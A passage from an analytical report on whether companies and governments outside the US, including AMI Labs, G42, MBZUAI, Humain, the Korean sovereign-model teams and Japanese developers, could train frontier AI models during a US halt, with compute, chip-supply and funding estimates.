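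Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, started the Paris company AMI Labs after leaving Meta. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun has long argued that predicting the next word will never produce human-level intelligence. AMI Labs works instead on world models, a less proven method. These models learn from video and other sensory data how a situation is likely to develop. They predict an abstract description of what comes next and ignore unpredictable detail, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

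A billion dollars would rent about 30,000 GB300 chips for a year, nearly as many as Ineffable Intelligence in London could afford. As with Ineffable, nobody knows how much compute AMI Labs' method needs or whether it will produce general ability. A halt that defined frontier AI in terms of language models might not apply to AMI Labs at all.

Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes image generators. Its founders helped invent the method behind Stable Diffusion, the model that made image generation widely available in 2022. The company has people who know how to train large models, but it doesn't train general-purpose ones. In December 2025 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, with Salesforce's venture arm as one of the two main investors.

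Switzerland's Apertus is a public project. The technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and published the training data and code along with the weights. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula, three times as many as A.X K1's and a third of the central estimate for Mistral Large 4.

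The universities trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole machine for about nine months, leaving the researchers and weather forecasters who share it unable to use it.

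## The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia can pay for their data centres out of oil wealth, whereas Mistral sells computing time years in advance to pay for its own. Both governments want AI to replace part of their oil income. The UAE is building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States, and Saudi Arabia has announced plans on a similar scale.

One party may pay for a Gulf data centre, another control its chips and a third train models on them. At Stargate UAE, the first large cluster on a new campus in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is constructing the buildings, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the machines, and the US government decides which chips may be installed. If anyone trained a frontier model there, it would most likely be OpenAI.

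### From oil to chips

Oil and gas revenue goes into state investment funds. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala manages about $385 billion and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) about $900 billion. The funds own shares in the companies that build the data centres, and the state can supply land and electricity. The Abu Dhabi campus will use nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). But electricity is limited even there, and at full size the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

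Chips are harder to get, because buying them requires Washington's consent. In March 2025 the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure, which helped its case for buying more chips, according to Fortune (2025). It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

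Much of the Gulf's AI money therefore goes to American companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX fund, Mistral's partner in Campus IA, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. So far Abu Dhabi has found it easier to own part of several frontier laboratories than to build one. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that MGX's latest fundraising brought in $49 billion. That would pay for a leading laboratory's research compute for nearly five years at today's prices, but MGX raised it to invest across the whole AI industry.

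### G42 and its American shareholders

G42 builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops AI products. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. Its other investors include Mubadala, Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake.

Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a board seat in April 2024. In return, G42 removed its Huawei equipment, moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, and let Microsoft audit how it used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft also said the deal was backed by a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments. American lawmakers still worried that G42 might pass technology to China. Later that year, the US government cleared advanced chips for the partnership to use at a site that Microsoft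 operates, The News reported.

In October 2025, the US government again approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle. A G42 spokesperson insisted that the company could safely house and own the best chips itself, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

A month later G42 got its own approval, for chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Bloomberg, *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions*, 2025). The chips are equivalent to about 89,000 H100s, two and a half times the cluster Mistral is installing near Paris. Together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

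By February 2026 G42 was also building a monitoring system to American specifications. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, called the system "unprecedented" and told Congress that it would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules.

The reward was the licence exemption of July 2026, which treats Emirati and American companies differently. The Federal Register names G42 and its cloud company, Core42, as the two Emirati firms whose approval expires in April 2027. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI have approval that does not expire. MGX has only a promise that officials will look favourably on its licence applications.

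G42's executives have therefore held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by TNW. Another option is a new company based in the United States. G42 has not made a decision. Either arrangement could secure its chip supply, but would also make G42 an American company and therefore subject to a halt on US companies.

Washington's willingness to approve chip exports may also depend on who is in power. At the February hearing, Democrats pointed out that a company with ties to Sheikh Tahnoun had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, months before the chip approvals. Helberg rejected any connection, and no inquiry has found misconduct. But a later administration could review approvals that its party had attacked.

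### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE and US governments announced the UAE–US AI Campus in May 2025, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts on ten square miles. If the campus had as many chips per megawatt as Mistral's site at Bruyères, it would hold about four million H100-equivalents, more than twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The first part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion.

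Only a small part of the planned campus exists. Nagraj reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) on 8 December 2026 that two buildings with a combined 200 megawatts were complete. Aletihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026) was more cautious, saying that G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had completed main stages of construction. Finished buildings still need working chips, so 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned campus, is an upper limit on what was running at that date.

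At the same ratio of chips to power, 200 megawatts could support about 63,000 GB300s. G42's own approval covers little more than half that number. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online, but the number of chips that have arrived is unclear from that statement. Microsoft has been more specific about its own sites, saying in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (an older Nvidia chip, about a third as fast as an H100) in the UAE and licences for the equivalent of another 60,400. Together these would equal about 26,000 H100s, all controlled by an American company.

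Most of the campus is for American companies too. The US Department of Commerce described the campus's computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). The wider agreement allows the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Reuters reported in May 2025 that G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest. G42's share would still be up to 100,000 chips a year, more than enough for a serious attempt to match today's frontier. The operators must also check who their customers are, mainly to keep Chinese companies out.

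In September 2025 G42 was still looking for tenants. Google and Microsoft were furthest along in talks to rent capacity, and Amazon, Meta and xAI were also interested, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). G42 was also considering chips from AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras, in which it owns a stake. All three are American companies, so buying from them would make G42 less dependent on Nvidia but would not reduce its dependence on the US government.

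War has added a risk that licences cannot remove. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In an April video, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the rest of the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, according to The Straits Times. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defences. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned, with details under continuous review. Spreading out the chips would protect them but make a single very large training run harder. Inference would be less affected because it can run at many separate sites.

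Abu Dhabi's government has a separate, smaller system, the Oracle-run cloud with about 4,000 Blackwell chips. G42's Core42 provides the infrastructure, and the emirate's Department of Government Enablement sponsors the system. CNAS lists it as operational. Its $3.54 billion budget works out at almost $900,000 per chip, compared with $60,000 per chip for Mistral's loan. The budget matches the 13 billion dirhams Abu Dhabi set aside for its entire digital strategy from 2025 to 2027, so most of it probably pays for other things. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would occupy all 4,000 chips for more than nine months, leaving none for the public services they are meant to support.

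### Who trains models in the UAE

Two public institutions do most of the training, and neither is named on the list of approved chip importers. They may qualify for the exemption for government agencies, but it excludes state-owned corporations and organisations that work under government grants. They could also rent computing power from G42 or a foreign cloud company.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) attracted attention first, with its Falcon models. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, was the largest open-weight model of its time. TII trained it on up to 4,096 A100 chips in Amazon's cloud, so an American company controlled the hardware behind the UAE's best-known model. TII then turned to smaller models. The largest version of Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, has 34 billion parameters. Falcon-H1 combines standard attention, which uses all the earlier text, with layers that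 compress that text into a fixed amount of memory, so long documents take less computation to process.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, has since trained larger models. Its Institute of Foundation Models makes the K2 series, which has no connection with Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that the institute built from scratch. The usual formula gives these estimates of training compute:

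| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters, all active | Pretraining tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | TII | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon-H1 34B | TII | May 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-V2 | MBZUAI | December 2025 | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion | 5 × 10²⁴ |

Training compute barely grew in the more than two years between Falcon 180B and K2-V2, and by this measure the UAE fell further behind the frontier. Falcon 180B used about a fifth of the compute that outside analysts attribute to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. K2-V2 used between a twentieth and a sixtieth of the compute needed to train a frontier model in 2026.

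The K2-V2 paper is still good evidence of competence. Before starting the large training run, the K2 Team used a model with 257 million parameters to test ways of lowering the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step. During the large run, progress stalled when the rate fell below 1% of its peak, so the team set a minimum rate. After pretraining, the team trained the model on longer documents and worked reasoning, then fine-tuned it on examples. The team reports that K2-V2 outperforms Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and approaches Alibaba's larger Qwen3-235B, both from earlier generations of Chinese models. The institute also published its data and training history, which lets outsiders check the work.

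"From scratch" refers only to the weights, since the training data included about 950 billion words of questions and answers that the team generated with a small Mistral model.

Some other Gulf models did start from foreign weights. MBZUAI and G42 (2025) launched the original K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, as a rival to models 20 times its size. They built this Emirati flagship on Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, after the UAE had promised to cut AI ties with China, though using published weights requires no dealings with Alibaba. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed the comparison with larger models, partly because some of the test problems had appeared in the training data.

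K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, is built on K2-V2 instead. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls it the university's first "fully sovereign" reasoning model. According to MBZUAI (2026), the university controls the data and the weights, but the American chipmaker Cerebras was one of its launch partners.

The newest release is K2 Horizon, a family of six models that MBZUAI (2026) launched on 3 September. The models range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, and the university describes the biggest as the largest fully open model ever. The technology site tbreak reports that the weights, code and training data are public and that the licence permits commercial use.

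The largest model's training compute can't be determined from its size alone. If all its parameters are active and it trained on as many tokens as K2-V2, training would have taken about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the central estimate for Mistral Large 4. If it is a mixture of experts with 30 billion active parameters, training on the same data would have taken only 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and both figures are well below 10²⁶.

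### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia started later and put its main effort into one company. Its Public Investment Fund (PIF) set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, develop models and sell AI services. The fund has allocated more than $40 billion to AI ventures, including Humain, according to the OECD's *HumAIn* (2026). That money has to cover chips, energy and connections as well as models.

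*Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that PIF now wants its companies to take less money from the state, and that Humain plans to sell shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Humain is also seeking $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors for new data centres, enough to buy about 42,000 GB300s at the price of Mistral's cluster. Trends MENA reports that Humain and the Saudi infrastructure fund are exploring another way to bring in institutional investors.

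Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, the 2030 target alone would cost $57 billion. Saudi Arabia's data centres, including those not used for AI, had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 megawatts in 2021. Two 100-megawatt Humain sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, were scheduled to open in the second quarter of 2026 according to Saudi Compute, but a schedule on an anonymous website is weak evidence that the sites are running.

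The United States approved the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for Humain in November 2025, on the same conditions as for G42. But Saudi Arabia has no exemption like the UAE's, so Humain needs a licence for each further purchase. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Fortune that bringing in outside investors would prepare Humain for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. Some Saudi companies' links with China could make such an arrangement harder to reach. The oil company Aramco has spoken openly about using DeepSeek's models, according to Fortune (2025).

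Humain has also signed deals with other American chip companies. AMD is to supply 500 megawatts of computing over five years for $10 billion, and Qualcomm another 200 megawatts from 2026. The Qualcomm machines are for inference, according to Converge Digest, so they would help Humain serve users but do little to help it train models.

Humain's own models, called ALLaM, are designed for Arabic. Saudi researchers built several early versions on Meta's Llama 2 and trained a small one from scratch. The version behind Humain's chat service has 34 billion parameters. A model of that size can be very useful to Arabic speakers, but it is not evidence that Humain can train a frontier model.

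Humain is now turning to Mistral for help. On 24 August, Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration between the two companies worth "hundreds of millions of Euros". They plan to develop models together, starting with cybersecurity and voice, and later frontier models that work well in Arabic. Mistral will also "explore" using Humain's data centres, but hasn't committed to doing so. If it does, Mistral would bring experience of training a large model and Humain would bring the computing power. Humain might learn a good deal from Mistral, though Mistral doesn't promise in the announcement that Humain will be able to train such a model on its own.

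### Could either country train at the frontier?

Neither country has trained a frontier model yet. The UAE has trained a competent model from scratch, but it is far below the frontier. Saudi Arabia has shown less, and its agreement with Mistral suggests that it would rather buy experience than build it up over time.

Optimists can argue that the UAE may lack only a decision to train a frontier model. If G42 has received the chips it can already buy, it could lend them all to MBZUAI for about a month, which would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Another eleven months on the same chips would roughly cover the experiments and failed runs included in the lowest estimate for matching today's frontier. Few European laboratories could assemble as many chips. Emirati leaders could also order the effort quickly, since the national security adviser controls G42, and they wouldn't need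 paying customers to justify the cost. Abu Dhabi also builds fast. Buildings for 200 megawatts went up within 19 months of the campus's announcement, while Mistral aims to reach 200 megawatts at the end of 2027.

This argument rests on the assumption that research follows once the chips are there. Anthropic credits gains in algorithms for its recent models, and those gains came from researchers who had run many large experiments. The Gulf has few such people and has to recruit most of them abroad, which missile attacks will probably make harder. Several leaders of the Falcon team left TII in 2023 and founded their own company, Adaptive ML. MBZUAI's institute has opened offices in Silicon Valley and Paris to reach researchers who don't want to move to Abu Dhabi, but a ban on training in the United States could stop the Californian staff from working on frontier models.

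Money can change this faster in the Gulf than in most places. A US halt might leave thousands of experienced researchers without frontier work, and Abu Dhabi could offer them high salaries and a large cluster. US law might still bind American citizens who moved there, but many researchers in American laboratories are foreigners.

Access to chips would remain the weak point. G42 needs Washington's approval again in April 2027, Humain needs it for every new purchase, and American companies control most of the computing planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. Gulf governments have spent years showing Washington that they can be trusted with its technology. Using that technology to overtake halted American laboratories would put their whole relationship with the United States at risk, including their investments there and the American military protection they rely on against Iran.

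## Japan and South Korea

South Korea and Japan already have large electronics companies, many engineers, and several laboratories that have trained large models themselves, all of which the Gulf states are trying to buy. But the South Korean and Japanese models have taken far less computation than Mistral Large 4. South Korea's government has now decided to put much more money into a single model. Japan's government has spread its support over dozens of projects, and SoftBank, the country's biggest AI investor, has put far more into OpenAI than into Japanese models.

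### The Korean tournament

South Korea's science ministry launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a competition between AI developers, in June 2025. Teams build a new model about every six months with chips and data from the state, and the ministry eliminates the weakest teams after each stage. The models were supposed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

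Five consortia entered, led by LG AI Research, the laboratory of the LG electronics group; SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator; Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's main search company; NC AI, which grew out of a video-game company; and Upstage, a start-up. The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, then held an extra selection for the vacant place and chose another start-up, Motif Technologies. It eliminated Motif in August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*). Three teams remain in the contest, which is now in its third stage, and the ministry expects to pick two finalists in February 2027.

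서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*, gives the scoring for the August round:

| Part of the score | Maximum | Highest score | Average of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Tests by a Korean public agency | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Panel of ten outside experts | 35 | LG, 29.5 | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 10.53 |
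| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG, 7.6 | 7.03 |

Motif lost even though its Motif 3 model scored 47 on the international benchmark, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry said this score made Motif 3 the best model from any country other than the United States and China. Upstage advanced without coming first in any part of the evaluation.

*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif lodged an objection after its elimination. Motif complained that the scoring had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four points, but any lead shrinks by that proportion when a 100-point index counts for only 25 points. It had a better case when it asked how the experts had reached their scores and whether the users knew which company's model they were testing. The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the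 teams beforehand, and that it wanted models people would use as well as models that do well in tests.

The tournament doesn't reliably select the team most likely to build a frontier model. Motif joined in February with a small research staff and had the highest-scoring Korean model six months later. Some people suspected teams of tuning their models to the public tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the company found no sign of systematic memorisation, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026).

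### What "from scratch" means

The ministry requires the teams to train their models from scratch, and in January it had to explain what that meant. A team may use published designs and code but must start with random weights and do all the training itself.

Naver lost its place under the rule. It had trained its own language model, but its image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers the model can process, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver declined to re-enter through the extra selection. Upstage faced a more serious accusation, that it had derived its whole model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. It showed its training records at a public meeting, and its accuser apologised.

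A model can pass this test and still be built with a good deal of foreign work. SK Telecom's newest model uses an attention design from DeepSeek, and most of its English web text comes from collections that Nvidia publishes. The company also used "stronger open-source models" to generate some of the training data. SK Telecom already has copies of this material and would keep them if the supply were cut off, but it would eventually have to find newer material elsewhere.

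### A.X K1 and A.X K2

SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) shows how a team plans a model around a fixed number of chips. Its engineers expected to have 1,024 H200s for about 75 days, and assumed that each would sustain 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 39% of its peak:

1,024 × 3.84 × 10¹⁴ × 6.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

They then sized the model and its training data to fit, at 33 billion active parameters and about 10 trillion tokens. The token formula gives 2 × 10²⁴, a tenth of the central estimate for Mistral Large 4. If that result is right, the chips achieved between 21% and 31% of their peak over the 73 days of pretraining, less than the engineers had planned. The range depends on how early the team added the last 512 chips.

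The team first tested its ideas on a 20-billion-parameter model. One of them, sliding-window attention, saves computation by limiting some layers to nearby text. It did well in small experiments but was unreliable when the team split long documents across many chips, so they left it out.

The other teams' first models took similar amounts of computation, as expected given their similar numbers of chips and shared deadline. LG's K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Upstage's Solar Open is smaller, with 12 billion active parameters, but was trained on almost 20 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

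A.X K2, SK Telecom's entry for the August round, is larger than A.X K1 but took a fifth less computation to train. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the model has 688 billion parameters, again with 33 billion active, and was pretrained on 8.2 trillion tokens. That works out at 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Yet its average score on 14 benchmarks was 32 percentage points higher than A.X K1's, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*. SK Telecom attributes the improvement to better data. Much of the added data was about using tools and writing software, which many current benchmarks test, so the model's general ability probably improved less than its benchmark scores.

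A shortage of chips limited SK Telecom's team. The team planned to use 512 B200s for about 70 days. It had collected 16.2 trillion tokens of usable text but trained on about half, because it did not have time to process the rest. This is good evidence that SK Telecom could train a much larger model with more hardware.

Upstage's results show that Korean developers already do well on Korean-language tasks. In the company's own tests, its second model averaged 85.4 on these tasks, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 84.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at 80.8 (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Both rivals are faster, cheaper versions of larger models.

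### Korean chips, promised and delivered

In the first stage, SK Telecom and Naver used their own chips, and the government rented chips for the other three teams. Government support has since grown from about 768 B200s per team in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second half. The ministry values the larger allotment at 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months, or nearly $7 per chip-hour, twice the GB200 rate in the 2025 rental survey.

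A thousand B200s running continuously for six months at 40% utilisation could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if a team used them for nothing else, that total would be below the central estimate for Large 4.

South Korea as a whole expects far more chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 over several years: up to 60,000 for Naver, and up to 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK Group and the carmaker Hyundai. If they were all Grace Blackwell chips, they would have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, more than half of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

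The government's share is the easiest to track. It ordered about 13,000 chips in 2025, mostly B200s, for Naver Cloud, Kakao and NHN Cloud to install and run. Private buyers don't have to report when chips arrive, so the 260,000 total counts promised chips rather than working ones. Many of the chips will never be used to train language models, because Samsung wants its share for designing and making semiconductors and Hyundai wants its share for cars and robots.

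### The new frontier project

By September 2026 the ministry had doubts about its tournament. It had spent about 200 billion won ($150 million), according to 헤럴드경제's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown how fast the leading developers were advancing. 서 reported that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that many Korean workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, did not accept the explanation that the world had changed. He said that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and that the government had lacked a strategy.

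The ministry continued the tournament but shifted its focus to models for particular industries, and announced a separate frontier project. The government will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares, possibly in a new company, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). About 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data.

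Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December with the ministry's AI spending intact at 9.4 trillion won, nearly half of it for this model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*). The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and choose the recipients around February (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모*). Work is due to start in March 2027.

A cluster of 10,000 Rubin chips at 40% utilisation would perform 10²⁶ operations in roughly ten weeks, based on Nvidia's published 16-bit speed of about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could be several times faster. The cluster would equal almost 90,000 H100s by Epoch AI's definition, which uses 8-bit speed. The cheapest plausible attempt to match today's frontier would need about that much computing power for a year.

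The plan's chip budget comes to $285,000 per chip, nearly five times what Mistral borrowed for each GB300. Rubin chips are faster and more expensive than GB300s, but the budget probably also has to cover buildings, networks and some years of electricity.

According to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026), the data budget is meant to produce about a trillion tokens, only a tenth of what A.X K1 trained on. That works out to about $60 for a book of 100,000 tokens, so the ministry must have in mind something much scarcer than web text, such as specialists' worked solutions or companies' internal records.

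Private investors have to match the government's money, which is the least certain part of the plan. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the total at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion in private money, and warned that the government might press companies to contribute (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"*). The total is about $12 billion, a little more than a leading American laboratory spends on research compute in a year.

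Korean companies can afford to build a frontier laboratory. SK Hynix, the SK Group's memory-chip maker, alone made an operating profit of about 47 trillion won in 2025. But Korean companies may not want to build one, because it would compete with the American companies that buy their memory chips. Samsung did not enter a team in the tournament, and its best-known investment in a model developer is in Mistral.

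Bae told the hearing that the ministry had first planned to give the frontier project to the tournament's two winners, but feared accusations of favouritism. It will now hold an open competition, which Motif and Naver could also enter. This could produce a stronger team, but it weakens the case for finishing the tournament. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model over those of the tournament's winners if the frontier project succeeds. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the ministry to say exactly what it hopes to achieve, because the frontier will have changed by next year.

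South Korean Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters on 2 October that competing on equal terms with American companies was unrealistic (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"*). He thinks 5 trillion won of public money and matching private investment could produce a model nearly as good as the best Chinese ones. Companies told the ministry that sharing out a thousand chips at a time would never be enough.

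The project depends on Nvidia delivering on time. If supply were cut before the Rubin chips arrived, the new laboratory would have money and engineers but would have to borrow older chips from Naver, SK Telecom and the state.

### Japanese models and their origins

Japan has trained models about as large as South Korea's, and did so earlier, but it has no single national contest and no clear leader.

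| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-100B | Preferred Networks | 2024 | 100 billion | from scratch, 2 trillion tokens |
| Sarashina2-8x70B | SoftBank | November 2024 | over 400 billion | SoftBank's own 70-billion-parameter model |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | LLM-jp | December 2024 | 172 billion | from scratch, 2.1 trillion tokens |
| tsuzumi 2 | NTT | October 2025 | 30 billion | from scratch |
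| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Rakuten | March 2026 | about 700 billion | DeepSeek-V3 |

LLM-jp is a public project in which universities and companies work together under the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. It publishes its weights, data and code. All 172 billion parameters of its large model are active, so training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than A.X K1 took a year later. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that also designs its own AI chips, used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train PLaMo-100B and has since concentrated on smaller models.

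Rakuten AI 3.0, the largest model in the table, is built on Chinese weights. Rakuten, an online retailer, presented it as Japan's biggest high-performance model, and users who opened its files found the settings of DeepSeek-V3. Adapting DeepSeek's model is legal and sensible for a company that wants a model that works well in Japanese at a low price. It gives Rakuten practice in fine-tuning but very little in pretraining.

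NTT, Japan's former state telephone company, trained its tsuzumi 2 model itself but kept it small enough to run on a single chip, so that banks, hospitals and local governments can use it on their own premises. This suits customers with confidential documents, but NTT does not present the model as a rival to the best American ones.

Sakana AI is Japan's best-known AI start-up, and investors valued it at about $2.65 billion in November 2025. One of its founders, Llion Jones, helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Sakana works mostly on ways to get more out of existing models, for example by merging several of them or having them do research on their own. This takes little compute, and it might matter a lot if AI comes to do most of the work of improving algorithms. But Sakana has not trained a large model from scratch, so in a halt it would need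 to use another developer's model.

### Japan's money and machines

Japan's main support programme for model developers is GENIAC, which the economy ministry started in February 2024. It pays part of a developer's computing costs for about six months and arranges for the recipients to share what they learn. The first round supported ten projects with about 8.4 billion yen in total, an average of roughly $5.6 million each. That average is about a twentieth of the estimated cost of renting the computing power for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Later rounds supported 20 and then 24 projects, including models for drug discovery, driving and animation.

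GENIAC has helped many teams learn to train models, but it splits its funding into shares too small to produce a large model. It also relies on American cloud providers. Twelve developers in the second round trained on Amazon's cloud, and LLM-jp trained its 172-billion-parameter model on Google's.

Japan has large AI computing systems of its own. ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer near Tokyo, has 6,128 H200 chips and slightly more computing power than Britain's Isambard-AI. Even with no other users, it would need almost 16 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. SoftBank said in July 2025 that it had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips with a combined speed of 13.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, these could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven months. The economy ministry had promised SoftBank up to 42 billion yen towards its computing equipment.

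In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported a much bigger plan for the government to provide about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years to a new company. Through the company, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others would build a domestic model with a trillion parameters, using about a hundred engineers. SoftBank would also spend 2 trillion yen of its own on data centres.

A trillion parameters is weak evidence of frontier-scale training compute. If only 33 billion of them were active and the company trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, training would take no more computation than A.X K1 did. The funding is better evidence. Spread evenly, the government's share is about $1.3 billion a year, which would rent about 37,000 GB300 chips at the 2025 price. If the company spent nothing on salaries, that would be just enough for the cheapest attempt to match today's frontier.

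According to the reports, the model is intended to control robots and machines in Japanese factories, where Japan has data that American laboratories lack. A company could succeed at that without coming near the best general-purpose models.

### SoftBank and OpenAI

SoftBank is involved in Japan's plans and is also a major investor in OpenAI. By February 2026 the SoftBank Group had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI for a stake of around 13%. This commitment is ten times what the government would give the new Japanese company over five years. SoftBank also agreed in 2025 to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for its own businesses, and it set up a joint venture to sell them to other Japanese companies.

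SoftBank can have good reasons to build a domestic model. Some customers, especially in government, will want one that no foreign company can switch off, and the state will pay for part of it. SoftBank Corp., the telephone company that builds the Sarashina models, is a separately listed subsidiary with its own budget. But a Japanese model that competed with OpenAI's would reduce the value of the parent company's stake in OpenAI, its largest investment. SoftBank has more to gain from a specialist model that it can sell alongside OpenAI's general one.

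A US halt would give Japanese customers more reason to want a domestic model that kept improving. But OpenAI's shares would probably fall, and SoftBank has borrowed heavily to buy them, so it might have to cut its spending in Japan just when the domestic model became more valuable. SoftBank would also be reluctant to defy Washington, since much of its property is in the United States.

### What the two governments want

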